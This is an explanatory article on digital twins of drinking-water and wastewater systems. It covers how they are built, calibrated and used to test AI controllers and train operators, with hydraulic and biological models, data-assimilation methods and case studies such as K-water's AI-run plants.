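# Digital twins of water systems for testing AI controllers and training operators

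## What a digital twin of a water system is and what it is used to test

A digital twin of a water system is a computer simulation of a particular treatment works or pipe network, kept up to date with measurements from the real system. Engineers can change something in the simulation, such as a pump speed or chemical dose, and see how the real system would probably respond, without affecting the water people drink. Utilities used simulations for design and planning long before the term "digital twin" existed. Part of the newer interest comes from artificial intelligence (AI), because software at some plants now chooses pump speeds, air supply and chemical doses, and a utility considering such software needs somewhere to test it first.

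### Running a water system

Drinking water usually comes from a river or a reservoir. At the treatment works, a chemical called a coagulant makes fine particles clump together, and the clumps settle in large basins. Filters remove most of what remains, chlorine kills microbes, and pumps push the treated water into a network of pipes and storage tanks. A wastewater plant treats what comes back through the sewers. In its central step, bacteria in large tanks feed on the organic matter and convert ammonia, while blowers force in air to supply the oxygen the bacteria need.

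Sensors along the way measure flow, pressure, tank levels, turbidity (cloudiness), chlorine and dissolved oxygen. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers close to the equipment, switch pumps and move valves. Much of their work is comparing a measurement with a setpoint, the target value, and correcting the difference. For example, if the setpoint for dissolved oxygen is 2 milligrams per litre and the sensor reads 1.6, the PLC speeds up the blower. The supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system sits above the PLCs. It sends sensor readings across the utility in real time and controls the automated processes, according to *Securing Water and Wastewater Utilities* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. Operators watch SCADA screens, change setpoints, and take over by hand when something breaks.

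PLCs and SCADA also enforce limits. *Digital Twin Applications in the Water Sector* (Ghorbani Bam, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a valve that can physically shut completely, but which the control system lets close only as far as 10%. These limits apply whatever setpoint a higher-level controller sends. They are often in proprietary code that the utility's own staff cannot access, which makes them hard to reproduce in a simulation. If the limit is left out, the simulated valve will close completely when the real one would not.

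### What AI controllers decide

An AI controller typically leaves the PLCs in place and takes over choosing setpoints and schedules. In a pipe network, it decides which pumps to run, when to fill the tanks (electricity is often cheaper at night) and how low the pressure can go before customers on high ground notice. At a drinking water works it mainly sets chemical doses, and at a wastewater plant it mainly sets airflow. Guri, a city in South Korea, tried an intelligent control system at a sewage plant and reported 14% less chemical use and 28% less air from the blowers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stable Water Quality Management and Energy Savings*. The city compared the trial with the period before installation, so changes in the weather or the sewage could account for some of the difference.

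Two methods are common in research on these controllers. One is reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error. At each step the controller receives a description of the plant's state (tank levels, pressures, the hour of the day), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. For a pump controller the reward might be minus the cost of that hour's electricity, minus a large penalty if the pressure anywhere falls below the permitted minimum. Training adjusts the controller to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The later terms matter because a pump that stays off to save money tonight may leave a tank empty for the morning peak. Early in training the controller acts more or less at random, and it may have to fail thousands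 of times before it performs well. No utility would allow this on live pumps, so the training happens in simulation. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (Liu and David, 2025) surveys 22 studies that used twins to develop AI and notes a standard concern that simulations tend to omit things like noise and sensor delay, so the controller does worse on the real system.

Model predictive control calculates its actions during operation instead of learning them by trial and error. The controller uses a model, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), where x is the plant's state and u the action, to predict the next few hours under many possible plans. It picks the plan with the lowest total penalty that keeps every x within bounds, carries out only the first step, then takes new measurements and starts again. *Operational digital twins in the urban water sector* (Valverde-Pérez, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes a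 version for the sewers of Gothenburg in Sweden, where heavy rain regularly makes the system spill untreated sewage. Every hour an algorithm looks for a pumping scheme that will keep the flow into the treatment plant as steady as possible for the next 12 hours without overfilling the sewers or exceeding the pumps' capacity. When the paper came out, an operator still made the final decision. The plan for full automation included a plausibility check on each recommendation and a return to the older, reactive rule if the check failed. Simulations suggested that the scheme could, ideally, halve the number of spills.

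### Twins, shadows and offline models

People in the water sector disagree about what counts as a digital twin. The most useful way to classify the candidates is by which way data moves automatically between the system and its model. *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues, 2018) divided the manufacturing literature into digital models, digital shadows and digital twins by degree of integration, and reviewers of water research have since used the same categories.

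The International Society of Automation (ISA) defines a digital model as one that exchanges no data automatically with the physical object. An engineer enters assumptions and runs it, so even a very detailed model may not reflect a pump failure from that morning. Water utilities have many of these ordinary offline models. *Developing A Unified Definition Of Digital Twins* (2022) notes that hydraulic models of distribution systems now often contain tens or hundreds of thousands of pipes, but that most utilities still use them only to simulate hypothetical days of average or maximum demand.

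In a digital shadow, measurements flow automatically from the plant into the simulation, but nothing flows back automatically; an operator reads the forecast or recommended setpoint and decides what to do. In a digital twin in the strict sense, data from the plant updates the simulation, and the simulation's output can also change settings on the plant. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) calls this two-way interaction central and also requires a twin to have predictive capability. Valverde-Pérez and colleagues report that some experts would accept a conventional model as a digital twin, as long as someone recalibrates it often with sensor data.

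For testing, the flow of data from the plant to the model matters more than the flow back. A test needs a simulation that starts from the plant's present condition and that testers can run forward under a new controller. Whether its output can also move a real valve is a separate question of who has authority to act. A digital shadow with a good predictive model can therefore replace a twin for most testing, and utilities generally call it a twin anyway. How recent the data must be depends on the use. Ghorbani Bam and colleagues point out that no single delay counts as "real time", since oxygen in an aeration tank changes far faster than the age of the sludge.

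The loose usage causes trouble for buyers. Many of the projects that Ghorbani Bam and colleagues examined were presented as complete twins but worked as shadows, with models that were only advisory. To become more than a planning tool, a simulator needs live data feeds, a way of correcting the simulated state, a map of the real equipment and its limits, and a scheduler that delivers answers in time. A product without these may still be worth having, but it will not show how a controller would perform on the plant in its current state.

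### Why utilities test in simulation

A utility has few chances to test a controller on its real water system. Water that leaves the treatment works with too little chlorine, or too much of another substance, can reach homes within hours and can't be recalled. If the pressure in a main drops too far, dirty groundwater can seep in through cracks, and a sudden surge can burst the pipe. Damage at a wastewater plant lasts longer because the bacteria that convert ammonia grow slowly. If a bad air setting kills many of them, the plant may take days or weeks to recover, and it discharges poorly treated water in the meantime.

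A live trial can also miss dangerous conditions because they rarely occur when engineers plan to test for them. If, for example, a storm coincides with a pump failure at random about twice a year, a two-month trial has roughly a 70% chance of never encountering that combination. A controller could then pass the trial without anyone having learned how it behaves in that situation. In a simulation, engineers can create the combination whenever they need to test it.

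Utilities and researchers use digital twins in four main ways for testing and preparation. They can run a new or updated controller through weeks or months of simulated operation before it controls real pumps. They can also use a twin to screen single actions while the plant is running, as the Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology demonstrated in December 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*, seven AI models predict coagulant doses at one-hour intervals, and a virtual treatment plant checks the predictions before the real plant acts on them. Staff can also rehearse failures. The American Water Works Association's page *Digital Twins* mentions control-room models for testing responses to fires, pipe breaks and power outages. Finally, operators can train on a twin, as pilots do in a flight simulator.

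These uses differ in how quickly they need results. The twin of the Changi plant in Singapore, another of the cases that Valverde-Pérez and colleagues describe, had to produce results within 24 hours of receiving the data, and even with that limit, computing speed was the project's largest challenge. A day's delay is acceptable for planning next week's operation but too long for checking an hourly dose.

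### Hwaseong, a plant run largely by AI

K-water, South Korea's state water company, lets software make more of its routine decisions than most utilities do. Its Hwaseong plant can treat 260,000 cubic metres of water a day and has 25 employees, who work two shifts in teams of four, according to Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025), which records a visit by Asian water utilities. K-water piloted its AI system there from January 2021 to April 2022 and had extended it to 43 plants by the end of 2024.

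Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, lists eight processes under AI control, from the intake valves to ozone. Models trained on one to three years of records make new predictions every one to five minutes, and the system uses them to set valve openings, doses, stirring speeds and filter schedules. Operators used to choose the coagulant dose by testing a sample in the laboratory, consulting a reference table and relying partly on experience, and they needed more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water. Now the software sorts the incoming water into one of ten classes by temperature, acidity, turbidity and conductivity, predicts a dose and applies it. Shin names standard methods for learning from past data, such as random forests, rather than reinforcement learning or model predictive control.

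Staff still watch the plants in real time. K-water told a visiting reporter in July 2025 that people step in when equipment fails or is replaced, or when the raw water is abnormal, because the AI cannot handle these situations (Segye Ilbo, *AI로 전력낭비 없게 정수… “年 92억 아낀다”*). K-water calls this stage Level 1. It planned at the time to complete Level 2, in which the AI would also handle abnormal conditions, by 2027. By May 2026 the plants were still at Level 1 and the target for Level 2 had moved to 2030, according to Asia Today's *사람 경험 대신 축적 데이터* (2026). Staff also make rounds to check the equipment for visible defects. Asia Today's *정수장 점검 61% 로봇이 맡는다* (2026) reports that K-water expects robots to take over 61% of these checks by 2030.

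*Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, published by the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, makes the stronger claim that the system ended reliance on manual intervention during crises. That may be fair for the muddy water that follows heavy rain, since K-water has built separate models for high turbidity and for storms. But the account from the site is the better guide, because it comes from the operator and is more specific about what the AI cannot do.

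The reported savings also vary. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* reports a cut of more than 4% in chemical costs. The Segye Ilbo report puts the fall in chemical use at 4 to 10% a year, and the Blue Dot page puts it at 14%. Asia Today reports savings across all 43 plants of 9.4 billion won in 2024 and 11 billion in 2025, against about 48 billion won spent on building the system. None of these figures has a clearly explained baseline, and better dosing and pumping account for only part of the total. In Shin's breakdown of about $6.8 million in yearly savings, $3.15 million comes from cheaper inspection, $1.94 million from chemicals and $1.44 million from electricity.

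K-water also has a "digital twin" of Hwaseong, which illustrates the naming problem. Shin describes a 3D model of the works that displays operating data and stores the maintenance history of each piece of equipment. In October 2025, K-water was still planning to add a decision-support system with simulation and crisis response. Shin's account doesn't suggest that K-water tested its dosing software in this twin before the software went live.

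### How common twins are

Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, report "8–9" documented full-scale digital twins in water, most of them advisory. Both numbers also appear in Ghorbani Bam and colleagues' review of 147 studies published between January 2015 and May 2025, but as separate counts rather than a range. Eight of the studies contained every component that the reviewers require of a twin. The reviewers identified nine full-scale installations after adding projects that had not been formally published.

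Of the nine, the reviewers class six as shadows that only advise: the treatment plants at Eindhoven, Bresso-Niguarda in Milan and Cuxhaven, the Gothenburg sewers, Porto's city-wide system and Valencia's pipe network. Changi has the means for two-way communication, but its twin also only advises. The reviewers had too little information to classify Strongford in England. The water supply company at Lushan in China is the only full-scale case they list as both advising and controlling the process, and they give no performance figures for it.

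Advice from a digital twin can still change how a plant runs. According to the review, the utility at Cuxhaven cut aeration by 30% and saved 1.2 million kilowatt-hours a year while staying within its effluent standards. Most utilities don't let a twin control equipment directly, largely because in most jurisdictions only licensed operators may do so, and they are liable for the consequences. The hidden limits in PLC code are another obstacle, because a utility can hardly let a simulation issue commands if it lacks the plant's own safety rules.

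Nine is probably an undercount, because the literature search covered only work in English that used the exact phrase "digital twin". It could easily have missed a utility that runs one without publicising it, or under another name. Grigg's *Digital Transformation in Water Utilities* (2025) estimates that around 20,000 utilities worldwide have the organisation and money for serious digital change. Even if the search missed nine out of every ten twins, the total would be only about 90, a small fraction of that number. K-water's 43 AI-run plants are not on the list, so AI control seems to have spread considerably faster in this sector than full-scale twins.

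## How a twin is built and kept in step with the plant

A twin is built on a process model, which calculates how water, chemicals and bacteria respond when a setting changes. Testing control software also requires a model of the PLCs, sensors and communication links between the controller and the water. Both models drift from the real plant unless other software keeps comparing them with measurements and correcting them.

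### Pipe networks

Twins of pipe networks are usually built on EPANET, free software from the US Environmental Protection Agency. An EPANET model represents the network as junctions, tanks and reservoirs joined by pipes, pumps and valves. At each moment, the software calculates the flow in every pipe and the head at every junction. Head is the height of the ground plus the height of the column of water that the pressure could support.

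EPANET's *Analysis Algorithms* sets out two kinds of equation. The first is conservation of flow. At every junction, the flow arriving minus the flow leaving through other pipes must equal D, the amount customers are drawing there:

ΣQ_in − ΣQ_out = D

The second gives the head lost to friction along each pipe. Engineers can choose between three formulas for this, and the Hazen-Williams formula is common for drinking water. In metric units it is

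h = 10.67 · L · Q^1.852 / (C^1.852 · d^4.871)

where L is the pipe's length, d its diameter, Q the flow and C a coefficient that is higher for smoother pipes. Take a pipe 1,000 metres long and 300 millimetres wide that carries 0.07 m³/s. With C = 130, typical of a pipe in good condition, it loses 3.3 metres of head. If corrosion has brought C down to 100, it loses 5.4 metres, and customers at the far end have about 2 metres less pressure. Values of C do not carry over to the other two formulas, since each measures roughness in its own way, as EPA's *Analyzing a Network* warns.

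The flows depend on the heads and the heads depend on the flows, so EPANET finds both by repeated correction. It starts with a guess (water moving at one foot per second in every pipe), solves a set of linear equations for the heads, uses those heads to adjust the flows, and repeats until the errors are small enough. Then it moves forward in time by updating the tanks:

new level = old level + (Q_in − Q_out) · Δt / A

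Here A is the tank's floor area and Δt is the time step, during which the software holds the flows constant. A step ends early if a tank fills or empties, or if its level reaches a point at which a pump switches on or off.

Some of these simplifications matter when the model is used to test a controller. In its traditional mode, EPANET delivers every customer's full demand whatever the pressure, so a controller could let the pressure in a district collapse and the simulation would still show everyone receiving water. The newer pressure-dependent mode reduces delivery as pressure falls, normally in proportion to the square root of the available pressure. If customers need 20 metres of pressure for full supply and have only 5, they receive half. According to EPANET's *The Network Model*, the software stops the inflow when a tank reaches its maximum level, so an action that would flood a real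 site may show up only as a closed inlet. Because EPANET calculates a new balance at each step, it also leaves out the pressure wave that runs through the pipes when a pump trips or a valve slams shut. Engineers need a separate transient model to simulate that.

EPANET can also track chlorine through the network. It models the chlorine as moving at the speed of the water and decaying on the way, with water mixing completely and instantly wherever pipes meet. It usually treats tanks as fully mixed too, which is reasonable for many tanks that fill and drain regularly but could hide a stagnant corner where the chlorine has run out.

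### Wastewater plants

A wastewater model has to describe living bacteria as well as flow. The standard set of equations is the Activated Sludge Model No. 1 (ASM1), and most of its growth terms have a form named after the biologist Jacques Monod. For the bacteria that convert ammonia, the growth rate is

ρ = μ · N/(K_N + N) · O/(K_O + O) · X

where X is the concentration of these bacteria, N the ammonia and O the dissolved oxygen. The maximum growth rate is μ, and each K is the concentration at which a shortage halves growth. Each fraction is close to 1 when the bacteria have plenty and close to 0 when they have almost none.

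Common benchmark values at about 15 °C are μ = 0.5 per day, K_N = 1 mg/l and K_O = 0.4 mg/l. At the usual oxygen setpoint of 2 mg/l, the oxygen fraction is 0.83. Doubling the oxygen to 4 mg/l raises the fraction only to 0.91, so most of the extra air is wasted. Controllers can therefore often save energy by cutting aeration.

Ammonia rises sharply if oxygen is cut too far. Suppose that a plant removes a ninth of its sludge each day and that 5% of the bacteria that remove ammonia also die each day. Growth then has to replace about 16% of them daily. For a single well-mixed tank, the equation gives a steady ammonia level of about 0.6 mg/l when oxygen is at 2 mg/l, and 1.4 mg/l when oxygen is at 0.5 mg/l. At 0.2 mg/l of oxygen, ammonia reaches 29 mg/l, roughly the level in ordinary incoming sewage, so ammonia treatment has practically stopped. A controller trained only on data from the higher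 oxygen levels would have little basis for predicting this rise.

Researchers compare controllers on shared simulated plants that use these equations. *LSTM-Based Neural Network Controllers as Drop-In Replacements for PI Controllers* (Adil and Vilanova, 2025) describes the older one, the Benchmark Simulation Model No. 1 (BSM1). Sewage passes through two tanks without air and three with air, then into a settler. One basic controller holds nitrate at 1 mg/l in the second tank by changing how much water the plant recirculates, and another holds oxygen at 2 mg/l in the fifth. The simulation first runs for 100 days with constant inflow so that the bacterial populations stabilise. It then runs for 14 days of dry, rainy or stormy weather, and researchers evaluate the controllers on the last seven.

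BSM1's seven-day test is shorter than the time sludge spends in the plant, which is about nine days. A controller that slowly starves the ammonia-converting bacteria could therefore finish the test before the damage became obvious. The Benchmark Simulation Model No. 2 (BSM2) deals with much of this problem by running for 609 days, with seasonal changes in temperature, and scoring the last 364. It also covers the whole works, adding a settling tank before the biological stage and equipment that thickens the sludge, digests it to make gas and removes its water. That water is rich in ammonia and goes back to the start of the plant, so a decision about sludge on one day can add to the load on the bacteria later.

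Scoring the whole plant also shows how much a local improvement affects overall performance. In BSM1's storm scenario, Adil and Vilanova's neural network cut the accumulated oxygen error in the fifth tank by 68.4% compared with the basic controller. When they used such networks for nitrate and for oxygen in all three aerated tanks, the plant's overall pollution index improved by 0.84% and its cost index by 1.47%.

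A twin represents a particular plant, which neither benchmark does. To turn BSM2 into a twin, an engineer has to enter the plant's real tank sizes and equipment, measure what the local sewage contains, and adjust the growth rates until the model reproduces the plant's records.

### Learned simulators and hybrids

A learned simulator replaces some or all of these equations with a model fitted to data, usually a neural network. The model predicts what happens next from the plant's recent condition and the controller's action. This is attractive where good equations don't exist. For example, no simple formula gives the right coagulant dose for a muddy river, but a treatment works may have years of records to fit a model to.

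Records of normal operation can be misleading, however. Operators raise the coagulant dose when the river is muddy, so high doses and cloudy water tend to appear together. A model fitted carelessly to those records could predict that a higher dose makes the water cloudier. The records also contain few examples of settings operators avoid, but a new controller may try those settings.

Other learned simulators copy a mechanistic model that is accurate but slow. Flow in sewers follows the Saint-Venant equations, which express conservation of mass and momentum in a channel, and solving them for a whole district can take hours. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized hydraulic neural operators turbocharging sewer digital twins*, trained a neural network on solutions of these equations for 2,871 combinations of pipe diameter, length, slope and roughness. The training simulations used simple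 wave-shaped inflows and included cases where water backed up or filled the pipe completely. The model worked on pipes outside its training data, whereas most earlier fast models needed retraining for each new sewer network or whenever a pipe aged or was replaced. For 485 pipes in Kowloon, Hong Kong, it cut the calculation time from 7,721 seconds to 0.4 seconds, with an average error of 0.18% in flow and 0.32% in depth.

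That result has limited direct use for testing controllers. The network takes the water depth at both ends of a pipe as an input, and in the Kowloon test it received the depth at every manhole. A test of a new pumping plan has to predict those depths because they can't be measured before the plan is carried out. Lin and colleagues also describe a way to find missing depths by searching for values at which the flows into and out of each manhole balance. A controller test would have to run this or a similar step throughout.

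Hybrid models combine data with physical laws. *PI-HydroGNN* describes one for drinking water networks, in which a neural network passes information between neighbouring junctions. Training penalises the model for errors in pressure and for predictions that violate conservation of mass or energy. On simulated data from three standard water networks, its pressure error was 39.9% lower than that of purely data-driven models. The penalties make violations less likely but don't rule them out, especially in conditions unlike the training data. A safer kind of hybrid keeps the mechanistic equations and uses machine learning only to correct their remaining error, although the correction can still be wrong in new conditions.

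A mechanistic model can usually handle unfamiliar conditions, such as a new pump schedule or an extra pipe, because water is still conserved. It fails when something it leaves out becomes important, such as a toxic industrial discharge that kills the bacteria. A simulator learned from plant records is most reliable for combinations of weather, flow and settings that resemble those records. A simulator learned from a mechanistic model can cover rare events that the plant has never recorded, but only if someone simulated them for training, and it inherits the original model's errors. Small errors can also build up when any of these models runs for a long time on its own predictions.

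### The control layer

In an ordinary EPANET study, a rule such as "start the pump when the tank falls below 2 metres" acts on the exact simulated level. At a real utility, a sensor measures the level with some error, and a PLC at the tank reads the measurement and sends it over a network to another PLC at the pumping station. If the tank is rising by 2 centimetres a minute and the link fails for ten minutes, the second PLC is using a level 20 centimetres too low by the end.

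*High-Fidelity Cyber and Physical Simulation of Water Distribution Systems. I* (Murillo, Taormina and colleagues, 2023) presents DHALSIM, a tool that reproduces this chain. It joins EPANET to virtual PLCs and a virtual SCADA server, which run real networking software and exchange messages in a real industrial protocol. EPANET calculates one time step and writes the levels, pressures and flows to a small database. Each PLC reads its own sensors' values from the database, but must request any other value over the virtual network from the PLC responsible for it. The PLC then applies its control rules and writes the new pump or valve status to the database, which EPANET reads for the next step.

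DHALSIM users can add random noise to the sensors, delay messages, or drop a percentage of them on a chosen link. At the end of a run, DHALSIM saves both the true state of the simulated water and the values that reached SCADA. Tests of an AI controller should use the SCADA values as its input and the true values to judge its performance, because a controller that receives the true values in simulation has better information than it will have on the plant.

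DHALSIM creates its PLC logic from the control rules in the EPANET file rather than copying a utility's PLC programs, so a hidden limit, such as a valve that may close only as far as 10%, appears only if an engineer knows about it and writes it in. Where a utility can't obtain the PLC code, it can at least send test commands to a spare PLC of the same type and record its outputs. The simulation also needs to include the physical limits of the equipment. A large valve may take several minutes to move, and a pump motor may need time to cool between starts. If the simulation carries out every command instantly, a reinforcement learning controller may learn to save electricity by switching pumps on and off at a rate that would wreck them.

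### Correcting the twin's current state

Even a good model drifts if its inputs are slightly wrong. For example, suppose a tank has a floor area of 500 m² and water flows in and out at 0.13 m³/s, so the level stays constant, but the outlet meter reads 5% too high. The twin then subtracts an extra 0.05 × 0.13 = 0.0065 m³ every second, or 23.4 m³ an hour. Its simulated level falls by about 0.047 metres an hour, or 1.1 metres a day, while the real level does not change. An operator who used the twin to plan extra pumping could overfill the tank.

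Readings from a level sensor can correct the simulated level, but sensors also fail. They freeze at one value, lose their connection or jump for no physical reason, so the data must be cleaned first. Simple checks look for missing times, impossible values and readings that never change. A stricter check compares each reading with the twin's prediction and flags it as suspect if it falls far outside the expected range. *Stormwater digital twin with online quality control detects urban flood hazards*, by Kim, Oh and Bartos, builds this kind of quality control into the step that estimates water depths and flows. But a burst pipe or a flash flood also produces unexpected readings. If several nearby sensors change together, an event is more likely than a fault, and software that discards each sensor's readings separately will miss it.

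Once the sensor data has been cleaned, the twin combines each measurement with its own prediction. Both are imperfect, and a Kalman filter combines them by giving more weight to the more certain of the two. Suppose that after an hour the twin predicts a level of 2.95 metres, with a typical error of 4 centimetres, and the sensor reads 3.00 metres, with a typical error of 2 centimetres. The weight on the measurement, called the gain, is 0.04² / (0.04² + 0.02²) = 0.8. The corrected level is 2.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 2.99 metres.

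A network has hundreds of junctions and only a few sensors, so the filter also has to correct places that nobody measures. Fayaz, Castro-Gama and Alfonso (2024), in *A Multi-step Data Assimilation Framework to Investigate the Effect of Measurement Uncertainty*, use an ensemble Kalman filter for this. They create many copies of the network model with slightly different customer demands and run EPANET on each. The differences between the copies show how uncertain each pressure is and which quantities rise and fall together. If the copies with high demand in one street also have low pressure at a sensor nearby, then a low reading at that sensor raises the estimated demand in the street. In matrix form the gain is

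K = P Mᵀ (M P Mᵀ + R)⁻¹

where P describes how the values vary together across the copies, M picks out the points with sensors, and R describes the sensors' errors. Each copy then moves by K times the gap between the measurement and its own prediction. Fayaz and colleagues do this first with pressures, then with flows and finally with demands, and recalculate the other quantities after each round.

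In tests on a model of the 317-pipe network in Modena, Italy, with 12 pressure sensors, 11 demand sensors and 4 flow sensors, the method reduced the model's errors as long as the readings were good enough. The correction made the model worse once noise in the flow readings passed 1 litre per second, or noise in the pressure readings passed a point between 0.1 and 0.2 metres. In a larger network with sensors at every junction and pipe, any noise in the pressure or flow readings made the correction harmful. One possible reason is that the experiments varied noise separately from the precision assigned to each sensor, so the filter may have given noisy readings too much weight. Adding a second type of measurement helped more than using more precise sensors.

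One alternative to the ensemble filter is the unscented Kalman filter, which uses a small set of deliberately chosen points instead of many random copies. Romero-Ben, Irofti and colleagues (2025) compare two versions of it, one that estimates pressures and flows together and one that uses two linked estimators.

Correcting the current state leaves the cause of an error in place. In the tank example, hourly corrections with a gain of 0.8 would keep the simulated level within about 6 centimetres of the real one. But a trial of tomorrow's pump schedule has no measurements to correct it. If its demand forecast relies on the same faulty meter, the simulated tank will still finish the day about 1.1 metres too low, even if it starts at the right level. The hourly corrections point to a persistent error because they consistently raise the level by about 0.047 metres, whereas corrections for random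 sensor noise would lower it as often as they raised it. From the size of the corrections, the twin can calculate that 0.0065 m³/s is unaccounted for and include this flow in its forecasts. Identifying the faulty meter takes more evidence, since an inlet meter that reads too low would produce the same pattern.

### Recalibrating demand and roughness

Junction demand and pipe roughness are harder to correct than a tank level because utilities rarely measure either directly. *Online Nodal Demand Estimation in Branched Water Distribution Systems* notes that demands at junctions are generally not measurable, although pressure and flow throughout the network depend on them. Recalibration software estimates demand and roughness by adjusting their values until the simulated pressures and flows match the sensor readings.

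Several explanations may fit the same readings. In the Hazen-Williams formula, head loss depends on flow and smoothness only through the ratio Q/C. The pipe described earlier lost 5.4 metres of head instead of 3.3 because C fell from 130 to 100, but a 30% rise in flow through the original smooth pipe would produce the same loss. A pair of pressure sensors therefore cannot distinguish corrosion from higher demand or a leak further along, though a flow meter can. Without a flow meter, engineers can open a hydrant by a known amount and see how the pressures respond. Timing also helps, because demand changes from hour to hour while a water main usually takes years to corrode.

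Calibration errors carry over into leak detection. The method Steffelbauer, Deuerlein and colleagues present in *Pressure-Leak Duality for Leak Detection and Localization in Water Distribution Systems* requires well-calibrated estimates of pipe roughness and demand. Leaks already present during calibration can distort both estimates unless the model includes them.

Utilities can recalibrate a model continuously instead of every few years. *Maintaining the long-term accuracy of water distribution models with data assimilation methods* compared several filters with traditional calibration and found the filters more accurate and better at handling uncertainty. Filters that run many copies of the model did well on a real system, while those that use a linear approximation of the model needed less computing but were less reliable when uncertainties were large. Faster models may soon make computing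 time less of a concern. Calibrating the roughness of one real pipe with the sewer model of Lin and colleagues took 0.26 seconds instead of 16.4 hours and gave the same value as the reference.

A twin for leakage and pressure published in 2026 combines state estimation with recalibration of roughness and demand, and its results show how much the choice of test matters. Its F1 score fell from 0.916 to 0.818 on independent leak scenarios. F1 combines precision P, the share of alarms that are real leaks, with recall R, the share of leaks that trigger an alarm:

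F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.916 would mean that about 8% of alarms were false and about 8% of leaks went undetected. At 0.818, both figures would be about 18%. The independent scenarios came from a 2020 competition in which teams searched for leaks using only flow and pressure readings of the kind SCADA collects. Vrachimis, Eliades and colleagues describe the competition in *Battle of the Leakage Detection and Isolation Methods*. The lower score is the better guide to performance on an unfamiliar network, but it may still overstate that performance because the competition's leaks were simulated.

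### When the network itself has changed

Recalibration assumes that the map of the network is right. Suppose two identical pipes supply a district side by side, and a repair crew closes a valve on one of them and forgets to reopen it. The other pipe now carries twice the flow, and its head loss rises from 3.3 metres to 12. If the valve is still open in the model, calibration software can reproduce the higher head loss by halving the Hazen-Williams coefficient C in both pipes, from 130 to 65. The simulated pressures will then match the sensor readings at every level of demand. But if engineers use the twin to rehearse a burst in the pipe that is still open, the simulation will show the closed pipe supplying the district, when in reality the district would have no water.

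In *DiTEC*, Degeler, Hadadian and colleagues (2025) describe a twin designed to cope with lasting changes of this general kind. They point out that a leak, a worn valve or a change in the pipes can make a network simulation inaccurate or completely invalid. A growing gap between the simulation and the sensor readings shows that the model is out of date, but the readings alone aren't enough to determine what the new model should be.

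DiTEC first learns rules about how parts of the water network normally behave together, for example that pressure at a certain junction rises whenever a certain pump is running. If these rules begin to fail, the software treats this as a sign of a lasting change. It estimates conditions between the sensors with a neural network trained on EPANET simulations. The neural network learns by filling in simulated values that have been hidden from it, which is much the same task as reconstructing conditions across the whole water network from a few real sensors. DiTEC then runs what-if scenarios and switches to whichever available model best fits the new conditions.

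Degeler and colleagues tested the system on the network of Oosterbeek in the Netherlands and report that it did better than traditional methods. The rules can help detect the closed valve, because closing it changes the relationship between pressures and flows even if recalibration can match the pressures. But they need a sensor in the right place, such as a flow meter on either pipe, which would expose the problem at once. With only pressure sensors at the two ends, somebody would have to go out and check the valve.

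## Why a twin that predicts well can still mislead a test

Engineers usually check a twin by comparing its predictions with what the plant then did. These checks often cover only a short period, under settings that the operators or the existing controller chose. A test of a new controller runs for longer and under different settings, so a twin can predict very accurately in these checks and still be wrong about how the new controller would perform at the plant.

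### Errors that grow during a rollout

In a rollout, the twin predicts the plant's next state, uses that prediction as the new starting point and repeats. Every step adds a new error and carries forward some of the old one. If each step adds an error δ and multiplies the existing error by a, then

eₙ₊₁ = a · eₙ + δ

Suppose a model of phosphate in wastewater adds an error δ of 0.01 mg/l every two minutes. After three hours, or 90 steps, the total error depends mostly on a, the factor by which each step multiplies the existing error. If a is 0.9, because phosphate tends to return to the same level wherever it starts, the error levels off at 0.1 mg/l. If a is 1, the error reaches 0.9 mg/l, and if a is 1.02, it reaches 2.5 mg/l. A check one step ahead measures δ but not a, so all three models would get the same result.

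Mohammadi, Stokholm-Bjerregaard and colleagues encountered this problem at a wastewater plant in Agtrup, Denmark, that removes phosphorus partly by dosing metal salts (*Deep Learning Based Simulators for the Phosphorus Removal Process Control*, 2024). They trained six models on 19 months of the plant's SCADA data, ranging from simple linear models to transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. All six exceeded 97% accuracy when predicting one step ahead on data not used in training. The group then ran each model for three hours from four starting points in different seasons, feeding its predictions back in but using the doses the plant had actually applied.

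None of the models stayed accurate throughout. Predictions from the linear models and from a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, drifted towards a flat line. Those from the transformer-type models kept varying, but often at the wrong level. The two linear models had the lowest one-step errors of the six, so they would have ranked best on the usual accuracy score even though they soon stopped following the plant. Phosphate probably changes so little in two minutes that a model can score well by predicting almost no change.

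*Multi-Step Simulation Improvement for Time Series Using Exogenous State Variables*, a follow-up at the same plant by Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues, reports a 55% cut in the mean squared error of rollouts. At every step, the researchers gave the model the recorded wastewater flow, temperature and phase of the treatment cycle, so errors couldn't build up in those inputs. They also trained some versions on the model's own predictions, which helps a model learn to recover from its own errors. A test of tomorrow's dosing plan would have to use forecasts of flow and temperature instead of recorded values, so some of the improvement would probably disappear.

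By 2026 much longer rollouts were possible. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) presents CCSS-RS, a simulator trained on two years of records from the Avedøre plant near Copenhagen. In these records, 43% of the values are missing and readings are 1 to 20 minutes apart. CCSS-RS estimates the plant's current condition from the last 512 steps. It then simulates the next 1,000 steps, about 33 hours, using the planned settings and expected inflow at each step.

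Across 10,000 test periods, its typical error (the root mean square over all the predicted variables) was 0.696. That was 40 to 46% lower than the error of two versions of an older method suited to irregular data. In a separate set of 5,000 periods, the error grew by only a third between step 100 and step 1,000. For ammonia, the error over the full rollout was about 0.8 mg/l, at a plant where ammonia normally ranges from 0.1 to 12 mg/l.

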